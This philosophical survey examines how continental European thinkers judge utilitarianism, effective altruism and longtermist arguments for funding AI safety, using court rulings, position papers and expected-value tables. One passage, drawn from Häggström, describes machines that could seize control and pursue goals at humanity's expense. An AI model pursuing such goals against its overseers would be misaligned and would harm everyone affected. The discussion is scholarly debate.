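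Defenders of the law argued, in terms most utilitarians would recognise, that the passengers are doomed anyway, so shooting down the plane shortens their lives by minutes and may give others decades. The judges answered that a person's life and dignity have the same protection however long that person has left to live. They added that officials on the ground can seldom know that nobody on board could be saved. They called it a "preposterous fiction" that passengers, by boarding, consent to being shot down. The state must protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

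The ruling has limits. The judges did not object on grounds of dignity to shooting down a plane with only attackers on board, since the attackers are responsible for what they chose to do and can stop at any time. The judges also expressly declined to decide whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives when an attack aims to destroy the state and society as a whole, which is the closest the judgment comes to existential risk.

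Eleven years later the transport ministry needed rules for self-driving cars. It appointed fourteen experts, including philosophers, lawyers, engineers and a Catholic bishop, chaired by a former judge of the same court. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced twenty advisory rules. Under these rules, protecting individuals "takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations". When an accident is unavoidable, the car must put people before animals and property. It must not choose between people by age, sex or health, and nobody may "offset" one victim against another. The commission thought that real dilemmas, between one life and another, depend too much on the situation for an ethically unquestionable answer to be programmed in advance.

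Yet in its rule against offsetting victims, the commission also says that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It reasoned that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be in the accident. If the program lowers the risk for every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest at that point, including the people it later kills. The commission compared this to vaccination, which harms a few people whom no one can identify in advance. It still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree on cases where several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save, though saving the most seemed reasonable to them.

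German official ethics is therefore less hostile to counting lives than the Singer protests might suggest. The judges and the commission objected to instrumental harm, such as killing a few to save many, but not to impartial beneficence. Research that reduces everyone's risk of an AI catastrophe is much more like the software the commission would allow than like shooting down a plane. Neither text addresses whether the money should have gone to bednets instead.

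### Caring about survival without utilitarianism

The best-known German argument for preserving humanity is not utilitarian. Hans Jonas, a Jewish philosopher who left Germany in 1933 and later taught in New York, made it in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979; in English, *The Imperative of Responsibility*). He thought that modern technology had given people the power to end or disfigure human life, and that older ethics, concerned mostly with neighbours and contemporaries, did not address this power. He proposed a new imperative to act only in ways that allow genuine human life on earth to continue. He held that individuals may risk their own lives but nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, so when that is at stake, people should give more weight to the pessimistic forecast than to the optimistic one.

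Effective altruists would agree with much of this, and Bostrom's rule of thumb about avoiding existential catastrophe leads to similar advice, but Jonas's reasons were different. He did not add up the happiness of future people, and the duty he described would be equally strong whether the future held ten billion lives or 10²⁴. He thought that a contented humanity which had lost its capacity for responsibility would also be a failure. He distrusted technological utopias, so settling the galaxy would not have appealed to him as a reason. His model of responsibility was a newborn child, whose helplessness is enough to put a duty on whoever is there, a view very different from that of *Practical Ethics*.

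The French opposition came from social science. Alain Caillé and others founded the Mouvement anti-utilitariste dans les sciences sociales (MAUSS) in 1981. Its initials honour Marcel Mauss, the anthropologist who argued in *The Gift* that giving, receiving and returning gifts bind societies together. The movement mainly opposed explaining everything people do by calculated self-interest, a habit its members saw spreading from economics. "Utilitarianism" in this sense is a theory of motives as much as of morals, and it does not obviously describe effective altruists, who ask people to give money to strangers. A reader of Mauss might still be uneasy about a gift chosen by cost per life saved, or one to people living millions of years from now, who can never give anything back.

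Caillé also took a leading part in writing the *Convivialist Manifesto* of 2013, which warns that humanity's growing power could threaten its physical and moral survival. It calls for limits, cooperation and recognition of mutual dependence. Like Jonas, the convivialists feared for humanity's survival but did not want to maximise anything.

The Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), a more recent German case, opens with an editorial by Jörg Tremmel, of the University of Tübingen, and two co-editors. They include unaligned AI among the threats to humanity's long-term survival and call for urgent action. Without mentioning Singer, they question the usual definition of existential risk as the loss of humanity's potential, because people elsewhere might describe that potential quite differently from Oxford scholars, "who sometimes delve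 in techno-utopian dreams". They propose defining it instead as a breakdown so severe that survivors can barely meet their basic needs.

### Utilitarians on the continent

Continental Europe also has utilitarians. In 1988, the year before the Marburg affair, the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher published a book on responsibility for future generations that relied largely on utilitarian reasoning. In 1991 protesters threatened to boycott him and other speakers at the Wittgenstein Symposium. By 2017 the driving commission had invited him to advise it as an outside expert. In Sweden, Torbjörn Tännsjö has spent decades defending classical utilitarianism, including a claim that few longtermists in Oxford defend, that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small and very happy one.

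Effective altruism also developed its own form in German-speaking countries. The Effective Altruism Foundation grew out of a Swiss branch of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, the humanist foundation whose spokesman had changed his mind about Singer. Members of this circle and the American writer Brian Tomasik set up the Foundational Research Institute in 2013, now the Center on Long-Term Risk in London. They gave priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. They therefore worried less that AI would end humanity than that it would help cause future suffering on an enormous scale, which they called an "s-risk".

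This changes the longtermist calculation considerably. Someone who gives little weight to creating extra happy lives cannot use Greaves and MacAskill's 100 trillion future people as a reason to prevent extinction, but can still consider AI the top priority. The group accepted impartiality, cost-effectiveness and concern for the very long term, so it is poor evidence that Germans are generally averse to this way of thinking.

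The best-known survey of philosophers, the 2020 PhilPapers survey, cannot settle whether utilitarians are rarer in continental Europe, because its totals pool all countries. The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers and received 1,785 completed responses. About 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. Deontology had 32 per cent and virtue ethics, which starts from good character, had 37 per cent. Respondents could choose more than one. About four fifths of those invited worked in six English-speaking countries, so consequentialists are evidently a minority in those countries too.

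The sample would also make any regional comparison doubtful. Outside those six countries, the organisers invited only philosophers who had published in English and whose departments had at least four such philosophers. This excluded anyone who writes only in German or French. The organisers concede a bias towards analytic philosophy, the style that dominates English-speaking departments. Europeans who write in that style are probably more like their British and American colleagues than other Europeans are, so the survey could easily understate a real difference between regions.

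A set of German seminar slides is one small example of how these objections reach students now. In *‘Philosophische’ Kritik am Effektiven Altruismus*, Leicht, a doctoral student in philosophy who also works on AI policy in Berlin, tells his audience that consequentialism is controversial because many people believe in absolute duties, political principles or special obligations to their families. He doesn't mention Singer, the hijacked aircraft or Jonas, and every item on his academic reading list is in English.

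## What do continental European critics say is wrong with the argument?

Some continental critics attack particular steps of the longtermist argument about AI, rather than only expressing a general dislike of utilitarianism. The most systematic critique comes from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates how companies and governments use algorithms. In its September 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp agree with longtermists that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks. But they object to the "problematic intellectual apparatus" that comes with this belief, which they accuse of technological determinism, false precision and an illusion of neutrality. They define longtermism as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions, so their target is strong longtermism.

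### Is superintelligence inevitable?

The first charge is that longtermists treat the arrival of superintelligence as a given. Loi and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in early 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence. They also quote MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who argue that business can go on as usual only if current trends in AI "effectively grind to a halt". The critics argue that accepting such a forecast limits every other policy choice, because people ask how to align a superintelligence with human values and stop asking which AI systems they want, who should develop them and under what constraints. Someone who expects AI to deliver fusion power soon may also overlook the electricity that AI companies use in the meantime. Loi and colleagues ask what happens if fusion comes late, or if AI helps to solve the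 energy problem but not the problem of its own water use.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, makes a similar point on a Carnegie Council podcast. She says technology reflects deliberate decisions about what to create and who benefits, rather than simply happening to people.

This is a fair criticism of how some AI companies talk, but the longtermist calculation does not depend on inevitability. Greaves and MacAskill need only a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century, and they need people to be able to change the outcome, since otherwise the money would be wasted. Loi and colleagues list Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call to shut down AI development as a pessimistic form of determinism, which is odd, because demanding a shutdown makes sense only if people can stop AI development. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the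 troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes a growing feeling among AI safety researchers that solving alignment will not be enough and that people may also need to slow AI down.

Some people who want to slow the development of superintelligence still hold a milder form of determinism. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a July proposal from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. The group's researchers think people can postpone superintelligence but cannot prevent it. A European who wants parliaments to decide whether anyone should build it would still have reason to object.

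### Probabilities nobody has observed

The second charge concerns the numbers. Loi and colleagues say that expected-value reasoning ideally uses objective probabilities, meaning frequencies that people have observed over many trials, as with coin flips. Nobody has observed a series of superintelligences. The probabilities in this debate come from asking experts about something unprecedented, and Loi and colleagues call the answers "personal judgments, not objective data". They cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that AI extinction has no "reference class", or set of similar past cases to estimate from. Umbau's *Philosophy Against the Present*, a long essay from the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, likewise accuses longtermists of using such probabilities to feign objectivity. (The essay also misreports one of them, giving Greaves and MacAskill's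 chance of an AI catastrophe as 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of the real figure.)

This criticism is partly mistaken. Since the mid-twentieth century, decision theorists have based much of their work on personal degrees of belief, because most decisions can't draw on frequency data like that for coin flips. A government that stockpiles vaccines against a virus that does not exist yet has no frequencies to go on either. It is harder to say whether such weakly grounded numbers can support such a large conclusion.

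Greaves and MacAskill have "some sympathy" with this worry and give figures that would make their argument fail. If there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of that chance, then $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives in expectation, against 0.025 for bednets. They consider this combination of figures unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious. Their view on this point rests only on judgement, as does the view of anyone who picks the lower figures.

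The objection also has a more formal version. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour they are betting on. Economists call this attitude ambiguity aversion. A donor who shares it might choose bednets, whose effects researchers have measured, over AI safety.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that an altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world turns out, not in her own contribution to it. Suppose she already stands to win $100 if the second urn produces a red ball, and is offered an extra bet on black. She should place it on the same urn, because then she wins either way. The odds of humanity's survival are already ambiguous, so paying to improve them need not make them more ambiguous. They also think ambiguity aversion is irrational, though they cite philosophers who defend it.

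The objection is strongest when one compares AI with the other threats Greaves and MacAskill consider. The table gives the number of lives $100 would save in expectation, under their three estimates of the number of future people. Spending $100 on bednets saves 0.025 lives.

| Use of $100 | Main basis for the risk estimate | 10¹⁴ people | 10¹⁸ people | 10²⁴ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | Surveys of the sky | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
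| Preparing for pandemics | Three methods, with results from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50 | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | Expert judgement | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Reducing AI risk is the only option that beats bednets on the smallest estimate of the future population, but the probability of an AI catastrophe has the least evidence behind it. Asteroids have the best-measured probability, but preventing impacts beats bednets only if the future population is enormous, which would probably require space settlement or digital minds. So no row in the table should persuade readers who distrust both speculative populations and speculative probabilities.

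Loi and colleagues also suspect a bias towards dangers that are easy to model. They suggest that human rights violations might erode democracy, which might stop countries cooperating and leave them unable to deal with a later existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI and say that longtermists give it far less attention, though they concede that establishing a bias would take research. But a longtermist could accept all of this and fund the defence of democracy for the sake of the far future. This objection is about which risks belong in the calculation, and Greaves and MacAskill already include the risk that an authoritarian leader uses AI to entrench a regime.

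### When the future outweighs everyone alive

Loi and colleagues also object that when longtermists multiply even a 1 per cent chance by "virtually infinite future generations", no benefit to people now alive can compete. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, makes a similar complaint. It was partly a response to the 2023 State of the Union address by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, which alluded to extinction by AI. CEPS says that longtermists single-mindedly try to avoid one worst case, and so cannot weigh survival against education, meaningful work or healthy ecosystems. It also says they overlook pandemics and other threats, which is untrue of Greaves and MacAskill. But it has a good point about AI's benefits. If AI can help to monitor infectious diseases or cut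 carbon emissions, slowing it down means losing benefits that longtermists should count too.

Anton Leicht, the doctoral student in Berlin, uses a game to show his seminar how expected value can go wrong. Each round, a player has a 51 per cent chance of doubling the stake and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything. Each round multiplies the expected stake by 1.02, so someone who naively maximises expected value would keep playing forever. After ten rounds the expected stake has grown by 22 per cent, but the player has only about one chance in 840 of having any money left. Leicht thinks a less obvious problem matters more, which is that people can get many different recommendations from a cost-benefit calculation by choosing which effects to include, so they can easily deceive themselves and others.

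Greaves and MacAskill discuss this under the heading of fanaticism and offer two replies. The first uses a sequence of gambles from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. It starts with a guaranteed benefit, and each later gamble has a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize, until the last offers an astronomical prize at minute odds. Anyone who doesn't prefer the last gamble to the first must, at some step, reject a slightly lower chance of a larger prize, however much larger it is. That seems unreasonable too, so rejecting fanaticism also has an implausible consequence.

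Greaves and MacAskill's second reply is that the probabilities are not so small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls a cyclist fanatical for wearing a helmet. They estimate that spending $1 billion would cut the risk of AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, which is a much bigger change. This reply works for a government, but at the same rate, an individual who gives $10,000 cuts the risk by one in ten billion, while the same donation would save two or three people from malaria. Greaves and MacAskill concede that things are "less clear" for individuals. The concession matters because the people who meet this argument at a course or a local group are individuals choosing a donation or a career.

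Defenders also claim less than critics often suppose. Greaves and MacAskill claim only that the world now spends far too little on the best long-term projects. They are not sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on them. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney compare the minimal view that the standard arguments support with a more expansive one, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

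Julian Müller, a doctoral student in practical theology at Tübingen, is more worried about what the arithmetic implies for people alive today. In an essay for the German-language theological magazine *Feinschwarz*, he returns to the thought experiment of a child drowning in a pond, which Peter Singer used to argue that distance is no excuse for letting a child die. According to Müller, Beckstead openly recommends in his doctoral thesis letting the child drown if the child comes from the global South. This is a stronger claim than the sentence quoted in the Karlsruhe essay, in which Beckstead calls it "substantially more important" to save someone in a rich country than someone in a poor one, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. Even the milder version should trouble an effective altruist, because Beckstead began with the principle that every life counts equally wherever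 it is and, by counting each person's effects on later generations, ended up ranking whose lives to save by country.

Loi and colleagues also say that speculation about extinction diverts attention and money from present harms. Häggström finds little empirical support for this claim. He cites a 2023 study by Grunewald, who found that after open letters about AI extinction made news that spring, attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially during the rest of the year. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety became more supportive of tackling problems such as bias. Häggström calls this evidence preliminary, and Grunewald could not separate the effect of the letters from that of everything else that happened in 2023.

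### Can human worth be added up?

The third charge is that the mathematics favours some moral views while looking neutral. It looks neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. But dignity and justice are harder to multiply than lives. Loi and colleagues say that other moral views lose out "not because they are less valid, but because they are less mathematically tractable". They insist that Kantian moral worth is not a quantity that can grow until it overwhelms present duties. Kant distinguished between things, which have a price and can be exchanged, and persons, who have a dignity that no price can match. The German judges in the hijacked-aircraft case relied on a similar idea.

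Greaves and MacAskill appeal to the size of the stakes to persuade people who reject utilitarianism. They point out that even most non-utilitarians think stakes matter, which is why so few accept Kant's view that one must not lie to save a friend's life. Loi and colleagues reply in a footnote that this appeal still treats people as containers of value instead of as ends in themselves, but they do not develop the point.

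The critics overstate their charge about rights. They say that a longtermist who takes existential risk into account can dismiss the human rights of people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill explicitly deny this. They write that even if the French Revolution had good effects in the long run, those effects would not justify the guillotine, because the rule against such killing is absolute or nearly so and because France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. A donor who funds AI safety instead of bednets also does not normally violate anyone's rights or use anyone as a means.

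Aggregation is a more serious problem. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, think we should compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them together. On this view, the claim of a child who will otherwise die of malaria outweighs those of a trillion people in the far future, because each of them can claim only a minute improvement in their chances.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that this would excuse too much. One Briton's decision to fight in the Second World War, or one person's decision to cut their carbon emissions, also makes almost no difference to any other individual, yet some people facing such decisions clearly have a duty to act. In a footnote, they thank a referee for pointing out a weakness in these examples, none of which involves passing over many identifiable people whom one could have saved. Bednets are an intermediate case, because the donor cannot name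 the children the nets will save, but each net lowers a child's risk of death by far more than one in ten billion. A follower of Scanlon can therefore reasonably choose the nets without caring less about future people as such.

### Acting across millennia

The Munich historian Roland Wenzlhuemer doubts that anyone can connect an act today to its effects thousands of years from now. He compares longtermists to Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, whose equations can predict the course of a galactic empire only because the stories are fiction. He also compares their calculations to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors, most of them unknown or inferred from the single case of Earth. In his view, the result looks like knowledge but only organises what we don't know, and more research would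 not help because information becomes scarcer the further ahead one looks. A contributor to Telos, a magazine of Spain's Telefónica foundation, similarly calls the very long-term future an "imponderable" that turns the discussion into metaphysics.

Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and agree that it is true of some decisions. They think extinction is an exception because it is permanent. We can know that there are no dodos today without knowing what they would be doing if they had survived. Preventing an extinction this century would therefore affect the distant future without depending on a long chain of predictable events. Wenzlhuemer does not address this reply, which answers much of what he says about broken causal threads.

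He has a stronger point when he cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that preventing one catastrophe is worth an astronomical amount only if later risks are low. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10 per cent in every century, humanity would expect to last about ten more centuries, with roughly 10¹¹ people in total. On Greaves and MacAskill's other figures, $100 for AI safety would then save 0.1 lives. That is still four times as many as the same money would save through bednets, but with 10¹⁴ people it was 4,000 times as many. Leicht tells his students more bluntly that if the world will probably end soon anyway, saving it today is not worth that much.

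Wenzlhuemer also cites Amanda Askell and Sven Neth, who use chaos theory to argue that even someone with no bias towards the present has good reason to focus on near-term effects, because those are the ones she can estimate. Their chapter appears in *Essays on Longtermism*, a book co-edited by Thorstad, for which Greaves and colleagues recruited both supporters and critics. The best philosophical arguments in this German essay therefore come from the English-speaking debate. Some Spanish philosophers do not share these doubts. *The importance of the distant future*, an article in a journal of Madrid's Complutense University, examines objections from uncertainty, political representation and population ethics and finds none decisive. Rueda, in *La adolescencia de la humanidad*, also defends a longtermist approach, for the sake of future animals as well as people.

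CEPS objects, from a policymaker's point of view, that longtermists set the discount rate for future costs and benefits to zero. Governments discount these because of inflation, because money could earn a return elsewhere and because the expected effect may never happen. But longtermists set only the part called pure time preference to zero, which means they don't value a person's welfare less just because it comes later. They use probabilities to allow for the chance that an effect never happens.

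Greaves and MacAskill admit, however, that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, points out that at a rate of only 0.01 per cent a year, our interests count more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people in a million years. He still rejects such discounting. If the whole universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and nobody noticed, he argues, you would have no less reason today to buy your partner a present for a birthday tomorrow. CEPS has identified a premise on which the whole case rests, but it gives no argument for discounting people's welfare as such.

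Riedener looks for another reason to care less about people in the far future. He considers whether we owe more to relatives, friends and those who have helped us, but concludes that this is not enough, because we also owe something to strangers, and a quadrillion strangers would outweigh almost anything. He then considers how different future lives may be. Our descendants might enjoy performances in which magnets move around them, or they might merge with each other as a form of friendship, and we cannot really appreciate goods like these. Riedener compares us to a Zen teacher who organises her life around meditation but privately finds it tedious. He thinks something is wrong with her life because she acts on values she does not feel. If we cared as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries, our lives would be inauthentic in the same way, and less meaningful.

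This argument is unusual and depends on a contested theory of what makes a life go well. It is also modest, since Riedener thinks people should probably do much more for the far future than they do now. He denies only that the United States, when choosing between aid to Ukraine and AI safety research, should treat 43 million Ukrainians as practically irrelevant.

### The danger without the distant future

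Häggström presents a case for worrying about AI that doesn't depend on counting future people. It is possible to build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize control, people may do so fairly soon, and the machines may pursue their goals at our expense unless those goals closely match human values. He also proposes to stop calling this a long-term risk, because many leading experts think the decisive breakthrough may come this decade.

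Most of the objections above do not apply if the argument counts only the eight billion people alive today. Suppose we use AI researchers' median risk estimate of 5 per cent, and $1 billion still removes 1 per cent of that risk. Then $100 saves 0.4 lives, sixteen times as many as $100 spent on bednets. This calculation does not depend on the distant future, and a normal discount rate would hardly change it if the danger is close. Even someone who refuses to add up small claims could support government spending on this scale, since $1 billion would cut each citizen's risk by one in 2,000.

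The complaint about unobserved probabilities still applies in full, because both the 5 per cent and the 1 per cent are guesses. The part of the determinism charge about whether anyone should build these machines also still applies. Julian Müller's essay also objects to ordinary concern about AI. He says that scientists are largely certain about climate change and its consequences, while evidence of that kind is missing for AI, and he suspects longtermists of preferring a catastrophe fit for Hollywood. In *El apocalipsis*, a magazine essay, the Spanish philosopher of science Diéguez (2026) similarly places AI within a renewed story about the end of the world, alongside war, climate change and old religious imagery. Neither point establishes how likely the danger is. People often take precautions against uncertain dangers, and a story that resembles an old myth can still be true.

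The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticized the argument in 2021. As Häggström describes their view, a sufficiently intelligent AI should be able to work out that killing humans to make more paperclips is wrong. If they are right, superintelligence is much less dangerous, whatever one thinks about future generations. Häggström replies that they confuse facts with values, because a machine might understand that humans consider the killing wrong and have no reason to care. He admits that the danger is not literally proven.

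He also complains that AI ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain why the arguments for it fail, and cites his own 2023 debate with Dignum as an example of how weak their explanations are. He says openly that his heart is on the AI safety side, but his complaint does apply to the AlgorithmWatch paper, in which Loi and colleagues call an AI catastrophe speculative several times without saying how likely they think it is.

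## Why do some European scholars call longtermism an ideology?

On 17 April 2026 the philosophers Alice Crary and Ingrid Robeyns spoke at a public event in The Hague organised by ESDiT, a Dutch research programme on the ethics of disruptive technologies. The announcement, *Doing Good in the Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026), said Crary would lecture on how some ways of thinking can unintentionally legitimise "Big AI". Crary wanted to know whom the longtermist argument helps, while AlgorithmWatch and similar critics mostly ask whether it is sound.

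In her talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), Crary describes an exchange between philosophers and rich technologists. AI companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the good of humanity. Longtermists give them a moral reason to put this ahead of nearly everything else, because the well-being of an enormous future population may depend on it. Compared with the well-being of so many people, the harm AI does now to workers, to people whom biased software misjudges and to the climate looks minor, and building AGI looks like charity. Crary quotes Elon Musk saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." In return, billionaires fund the institutes that develop and spread these ideas. Her largest example is the Future of Life Institute, to which Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $650 million in 2021.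 Six weeks before giving this talk, Crary told the Oxford Union in *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering* (2026) that AI companies' talk of safeguarding humanity resembles oil companies' talk of saving polar bears.

Crary comes closest to defining "ideology" in a note in an earlier essay, *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), where she faults another philosopher for treating longtermism as "a mere set of ideas" when it is a "materially significant ideology". Judging by how she uses the word, she means ideas that help an unjust economic order survive by drawing money and attention away from its injustices and letting the people who profit from it think well of themselves. She grants that many longtermists, including donors, are sincere, but thinks this does not excuse the movement.

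Crary works at the New School in New York and at Oxford, so her lecture is evidence that a Dutch institution wanted to hear this criticism, not that Dutch scholars came up with it. Earlier, in 2023, Samuel Scheffler of New York University gave TU Delft's Van Hasselt Lecture and, according to the university's *Samuel Scheffler visited the Delft Digital Ethics Centre*, also challenged longtermism.

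Robeyns does work in the Netherlands, at Utrecht University, and her writing about giving is much milder. In *Some thoughts on charitable donations* (2025), she has "only praise" for people who give away a tenth of their income, often on effective altruists' advice, though she chooses other recipients herself. She is best known for limitarianism, the view that there should be a limit on how much wealth one person can have. Harvard Kennedy School's *Ingrid Robeyns on Limitarianism* (2025) lists some of her reasons: many large fortunes come from historical injustices, extreme inequality undermines democracy, and extreme wealth is ecologically destructive. A limitarian would object to a billionaire deciding which AI research gets done, whether or not the billionaire was a longtermist, but could still think that AI might kill everyone.

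Eric Schliesser of the University of Amsterdam also separates longtermism from the rest of effective altruism. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), he calls the good that effective altruists have done outside longtermism "mostly wonderful stuff". He also reminds them that they benefited from fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of their biggest funders. In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024), Schliesser finds it odd that effective altruists see themselves as a movement but seldom try to change institutions, and he wonders whether that is because they recruit people who do well under the existing ones. Crary goes further than either of her Dutch colleagues and also rejects the reasoning behind the malaria nets.

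### How TESCREAL reached European readers

Émile Torres, an American philosopher, once belonged to the circles that Crary describes. Torres was a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil and wrote for the Future of Life Institute before turning against longtermism in 2019. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL. DAIR, a research institute that Gebru founded, explains on its page *TESCREAL* that the letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and extropians were an early group of them. Singularitarians expect runaway growth in machine intelligence, and cosmists look forward to a civilisation spread through space.

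In an April 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say people building AGI use the language of safety to evade accountability. They want researchers to make systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of one system meant to do everything.

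Torres reached German readers through *An odd and peculiar ideology*, Menhard's 2023 interview on netzpolitik.org, a news site about digital rights. Torres was then a doctoral candidate in Hannover, and so not entirely a foreign critic. Torres uses "ideology" more loosely than Crary, to mean a quasi-religious belief system that promises a utopia, and names two dangers. The first is that any disaster short of extinction starts to look trivial. Bostrom, for example, once wrote that even the world wars and the AIDS pandemic were "mere ripples on the great sea of life". The second is that a believer who thinks someone is standing between humanity and utopia may decide to kill them.

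Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, responded to this second worry in *Treacherous Utopia*, an article in FARSIGHT, the magazine of a futures institute in Copenhagen. He said he had never met a longtermist who condoned violence, and that effective altruists constantly debate the paradoxes of near-infinite value. He pointed out that religion has led to wars and that the search for justice led to the Gulag, and asked critics to look at what people actually believe and do.

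Torres's main example is Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb illicit data centres even at some risk of nuclear war. The proposal is alarming, but Yudkowsky's reasoning does not depend on valuing future generations. If AI would otherwise kill all eight billion people alive, a war that killed five billion would be the lesser disaster even for someone who cared only about people alive today. Torres's historical cases, Nazi Germany and the Taiping rebellion, show that utopian movements can kill on a vast scale, but not how likely longtermism is to do so.

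In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative at all. It applies both to Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop, and to people racing to build AGI, so it predicts very little about where someone stands on the most important practical question.

Both European interviews appeared in English, which limits their potential readership. Some European authors have written books in their own languages about the beliefs of the technology industry's leaders, including Thibault Prévost's *Les prophètes de l'IA* (2024), Irene Doda's *L'utopia dei miliardari* (2024) and Rainer Mühlhoff's *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* (2025).

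### Whose potential?

Yannick Nepomuk Fritz's Karlsruhe essay in Umbau cites Torres repeatedly but also uses German-language scholarship on transhumanism. Fritz focuses on the phrase "humanity's potential". Longtermists define an existential catastrophe partly as the permanent loss of that potential, so whoever decides what the potential is also decides what counts as a catastrophe. Fritz traces the longtermist idea of this potential to transhumanism, the dream of settling space and total utilitarianism.

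Bostrom's writings support this reading. He counts permanently losing the chance to become posthuman as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive, and he estimated that humanity loses about 10³⁸ potential lives for each century it delays colonising our supercluster of galaxies. Fritz cites research by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two insiders critical of the field, suggesting that only a minority of people hold utilitarian or transhumanist views. A small group has thus defined a neutral-sounding term around its own hopes. This is why Cremer and Kemp want democratic checks on such work.

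Fritz also brings up eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957, thought the search for a eugenic policy was urgent and inspiring. Bostrom's early list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", meaning that less intelligent people might have more children than talented ones. He expected, however, that people would become able to enhance human intellect.

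Some of the leading figures have well-documented connections with transhumanism. Bostrom joined the extropians' email list as a graduate student and helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky was on the same email list. Sandberg admitted to FARSIGHT that he probably fits every letter of TESCREAL. A researcher at Bostrom's institute told Taillandier and colleagues that effective altruism was "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense".

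The critics give different accounts of whether effective altruism or longtermism came first. Torres told Menhard that effective altruists discovered Bostrom's work in the early 2010s and became longtermists as a result. In 2023 Crary, too, called longtermism an outgrowth of effective altruism, but in The Hague she said that longtermism came first and that effective altruism had roots in AI circles. Her evidence is that Toby Ord, who founded Giving What We Can with MacAskill, was collaborating with Bostrom by 2006, and that Yudkowsky used the words "effective altruism" in a 2007 blog post. This shows that the groups knew each other early, but it does not explain why Giving What We Can began as a club for people worried about poverty.

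The case for AI safety also doesn't need the transhumanist parts of longtermism, since Greaves and MacAskill reach the same conclusion with their smallest estimate of the future population, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth. The objection to "potential" is strongest when longtermists describe a peaceful, unenhanced humanity that stays on Earth as a catastrophe, but almost any definition of catastrophe would include human extinction.

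### What effective altruists do all day

Crary, Torres and Fritz mostly read and judge what longtermists have published. Taillandier and colleagues, who work in Britain, instead interviewed people about what they did. About 60 of their more than 200 interviews concerned AI safety, existential risk, effective altruism or transhumanism, and the rest dealt with tropical diseases and lab-grown meat. They wanted to know how people with no training in a field decide what is worth funding in it, and they call the resulting rankings and estimates "metric work".

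One of their examples is Max Dalton, who later led the Centre for Effective Altruism. After studying philosophy, politics and economics, he estimated how much good one more dollar would do for research on neglected tropical diseases. Specialists had adopted the word "neglected" to distinguish these diseases from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS, which already attracted donors. Dalton set aside the specialists' definition and counted all of them together because he thought malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS were underfunded too. He may have been right about the funding, and Giving What We Can used his work to justify its rankings of charities.

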